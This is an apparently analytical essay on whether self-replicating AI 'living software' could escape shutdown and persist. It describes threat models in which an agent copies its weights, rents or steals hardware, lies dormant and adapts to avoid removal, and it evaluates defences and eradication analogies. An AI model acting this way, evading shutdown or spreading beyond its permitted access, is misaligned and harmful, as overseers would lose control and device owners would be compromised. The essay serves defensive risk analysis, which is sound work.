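*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argues that people could not shut down an AI model that can earn enough to pay for its own copying and can adapt to avoid shutdown. By the time a model can do this, the post argues, people will already have shared its weights through file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete them. Switching off the Internet would gradually starve cities, because the world's supply of goods depends on it. Even restarting every cloud provider would not be enough, since a copy could lie dormant on somebody's computer or a person could download the model and run it again. The model could spread again from a single surviving copy, and selection would favour the copies best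 at preserving themselves. The post puts the chance of an irreversible and gradual loss of control at 60 per cent if a model reaches that level of adaptation, but concedes that early versions could be "very dumb" and that society might stop them.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, described a similar route in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. He said nobody would turn off an agent that moved to rented or stolen hardware, because whoever was paying for the hardware would either be the agent itself or not know the agent was there. Responding to talk of rogue AI, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents in recent incidents did what their training had rewarded, in test environments with very lax security. His point is about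 why agents escape, and it gives no reason to think an escaped agent would be easy to remove.

Stored copies that can never all be deleted would not be enough to make living software permanent. If each running copy makes fewer than one further copy on average before somebody removes it, a copy that starts running on an old laptop causes a short outbreak that dies out. People could use the stored file to restart the replicator forever, but a population that dies out after every restart is not living software. To become permanent, the population would have to adapt quickly enough to keep that average at one or above while people worked to lower it.

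If people can remove such populations, it is better to ask how much of the time one would exist. Over a long period, the share is

average duration ÷ (average duration + average gap).

At a founding rate of 5 per cent a year, an average of twenty years would pass between the elimination of one population and the founding of the next. If defenders took two years to eliminate each population, living software would exist about 9 per cent of the time. If they took twenty years, it would exist half the time. Past a true point of no return, a population would last indefinitely.

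### What defences could change

No single defence has to be perfect to defeat the claim that living software will come whatever anyone does, but defences together have to keep improving. If they cut the yearly chance of living software appearing from a steady 5 per cent to a steady 1 per cent, the chance that it appears within fifty years falls from 92 to 39 per cent, but the chance that it eventually appears is still 100 per cent.

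One approach is to make manufacturers sell safer devices. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act, whose security rules took effect in April 2024, bans easily guessable default passwords on connected products. The evidence for the ban is indirect but reasonable. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that early versions of Mirai captured large numbers of cameras and routers by trying just 64 combinations of username and password. But a British law does not clean devices people already own or cover devices sold elsewhere, and a password rule cannot help with television boxes that leave the factory infected. The supply of weak devices can also grow quickly. Mint's *The FBI destroyed an internet weapon, but criminals picked up the pieces* describes a network of hijacked Android devices that grew from at least 74,000 in 2023 to more than ten million two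 years later.

Quarantine, in which an Internet provider limits infected customers to a short list of safe websites, has the best evidence, because researchers measured it during the Mirai outbreak. If infections end at a constant rate, the clearance figures from that outbreak imply that they last about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days when customers aren't notified. For an AI replicator that doubles every 100 hours, infections must last about six days on average to keep its numbers steady. Quarantine would therefore eliminate it only if providers serving about nine in ten of the vulnerable devices took part. This estimate assumes that the replicator spreads evenly and has no other losses, but it suggests that quarantine by a few providers would not be enough.

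Identity checks on people who buy computing would make it harder for an agent to rent servers. In 2025 tests by Black and colleagues, models were already good at navigating cloud companies' websites but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping long-term access to a server. The checks would have to cover sellers such as SporeStack, which asks for no identification, and they would not stop an agent that broke into machines or used a stolen account. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic considered the last case, a replicator that would steal people's login details for commercial AI services.

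AI could also find and repair security flaws before attackers use them. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, urges defenders to put AI agents throughout their own networks for this reason, but gives no data on how well this would work. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* calls the future balance between attack and defence an open question. Finding a flaw is often easier than getting the patch installed. For example, the patch for the flaw WannaCry used had already been available for months. AI could therefore help most where it also installs the patches. If a device's maker has stopped issuing updates, someone else would have to write the patch and have permission to install it.

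Limits on the release of open-weight models would act earlier, on the supply of founders. SecureWorld's *Alert* points out that Anthropic or a regulator can switch off Anthropic's model Mythos, as happened in June 2026, whereas anyone can download and run GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking and related tasks when it was released. Safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. EquiStamp and the non-profit FAR.AI found that safeguards can be removed with practically any method that turns up in a web search, and Canal says nobody has a robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

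GLM-5.2 can no longer be withdrawn, but it is too large for cheap devices. A small model with similar abilities is still missing, so limiting releases could have some effect. It would probably only delay the result, because people can train small models on the output of larger ones. Delay can still be valuable. In the case where the risk keeps falling at 10 per cent a year indefinitely, preventing any founding for the first ten years would lower the chance of one ever happening from 39 to about 17 per cent. That assumes defences would improve just as quickly in a decade without an attack to prompt them.

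### What eradication takes

People have deliberately eradicated a few widespread organisms, and smallpox shows what success required. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease, it still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus had no animal host, most cases produced an unmistakable rash, and a vaccine gave lasting protection. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of everyone on Earth. Malaria lacks most of these weaknesses, and in 1969 the organisation gave up trying to eradicate it worldwide.

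A television box shows no visible sign that it is infected, though an AI replicator might produce one. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers expect a worm to have to choose between speed and stealth, because sending files of several gigabytes to newly infected devices would produce noticeable traffic. A replicator that copies only its harness could avoid most of that traffic.

The larger difference is immunity. People who recovered from smallpox or were vaccinated were protected against it, but removing a program from a device does not protect the device from being infected again. In August 2025 the FBI disrupted a botnet, leaving as many as 95,000 devices without a controller. Criminals raced to take them over, and a rival botnet, Aisuru, captured more than a quarter, Mint reports.

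The smallpox eradication campaign ended the virus's spread without destroying every copy. The virus survives in two high-security laboratories, in the United States and Russia, and in 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham died of an infection linked to a laboratory there. Defenders of the Internet could likewise aim to stop living software from spreading, without having to find every file of model weights.

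The New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, required a different method. Females usually mate only once, so American scientists bred huge numbers of males, sterilised them with radiation and released them from aircraft. If an area has a million wild females and a million wild males, and planes release nine million sterile males in each generation, only one mating in ten is fertile. If each fertile mating leads to five surviving daughters, the next generation has 500,000 females. The sterile males then outnumber the wild ones by 18 to one. The next three generations have about 132,000, 9,500 and 50 females, and the one after that has none. Screwworms become easier to remove as their population shrinks, whereas the last infected computers are usually the hardest to find.

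Software has a rough equivalent. Many devices can belong to only one botnet at a time, so a harmless program could keep a harmful one out by taking its place. Somebody appears to have tried this in 2016 with Hajime, a worm that spread to the same kinds of device as Mirai and blocked some of the routes other malware used. Restarting a device removed Hajime and its protection. A government that tried this approach would also have to break into its citizens' devices.

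By the early 2000s the screwworm campaign had pushed the fly back through Mexico and Central America to Panama, where planes kept releasing sterile males to maintain a barrier. The barrier failed in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the fly, which had survived in South America, was back in Mexico. Neglected devices would similarly preserve a wild program after owners had cleaned the rest of the Internet. Defenders would then have to keep funding protection against something that most people no longer encountered. If they cut back each time the danger seemed to have passed, the hazard rate would climb again, and its sum over time would grow without limit.
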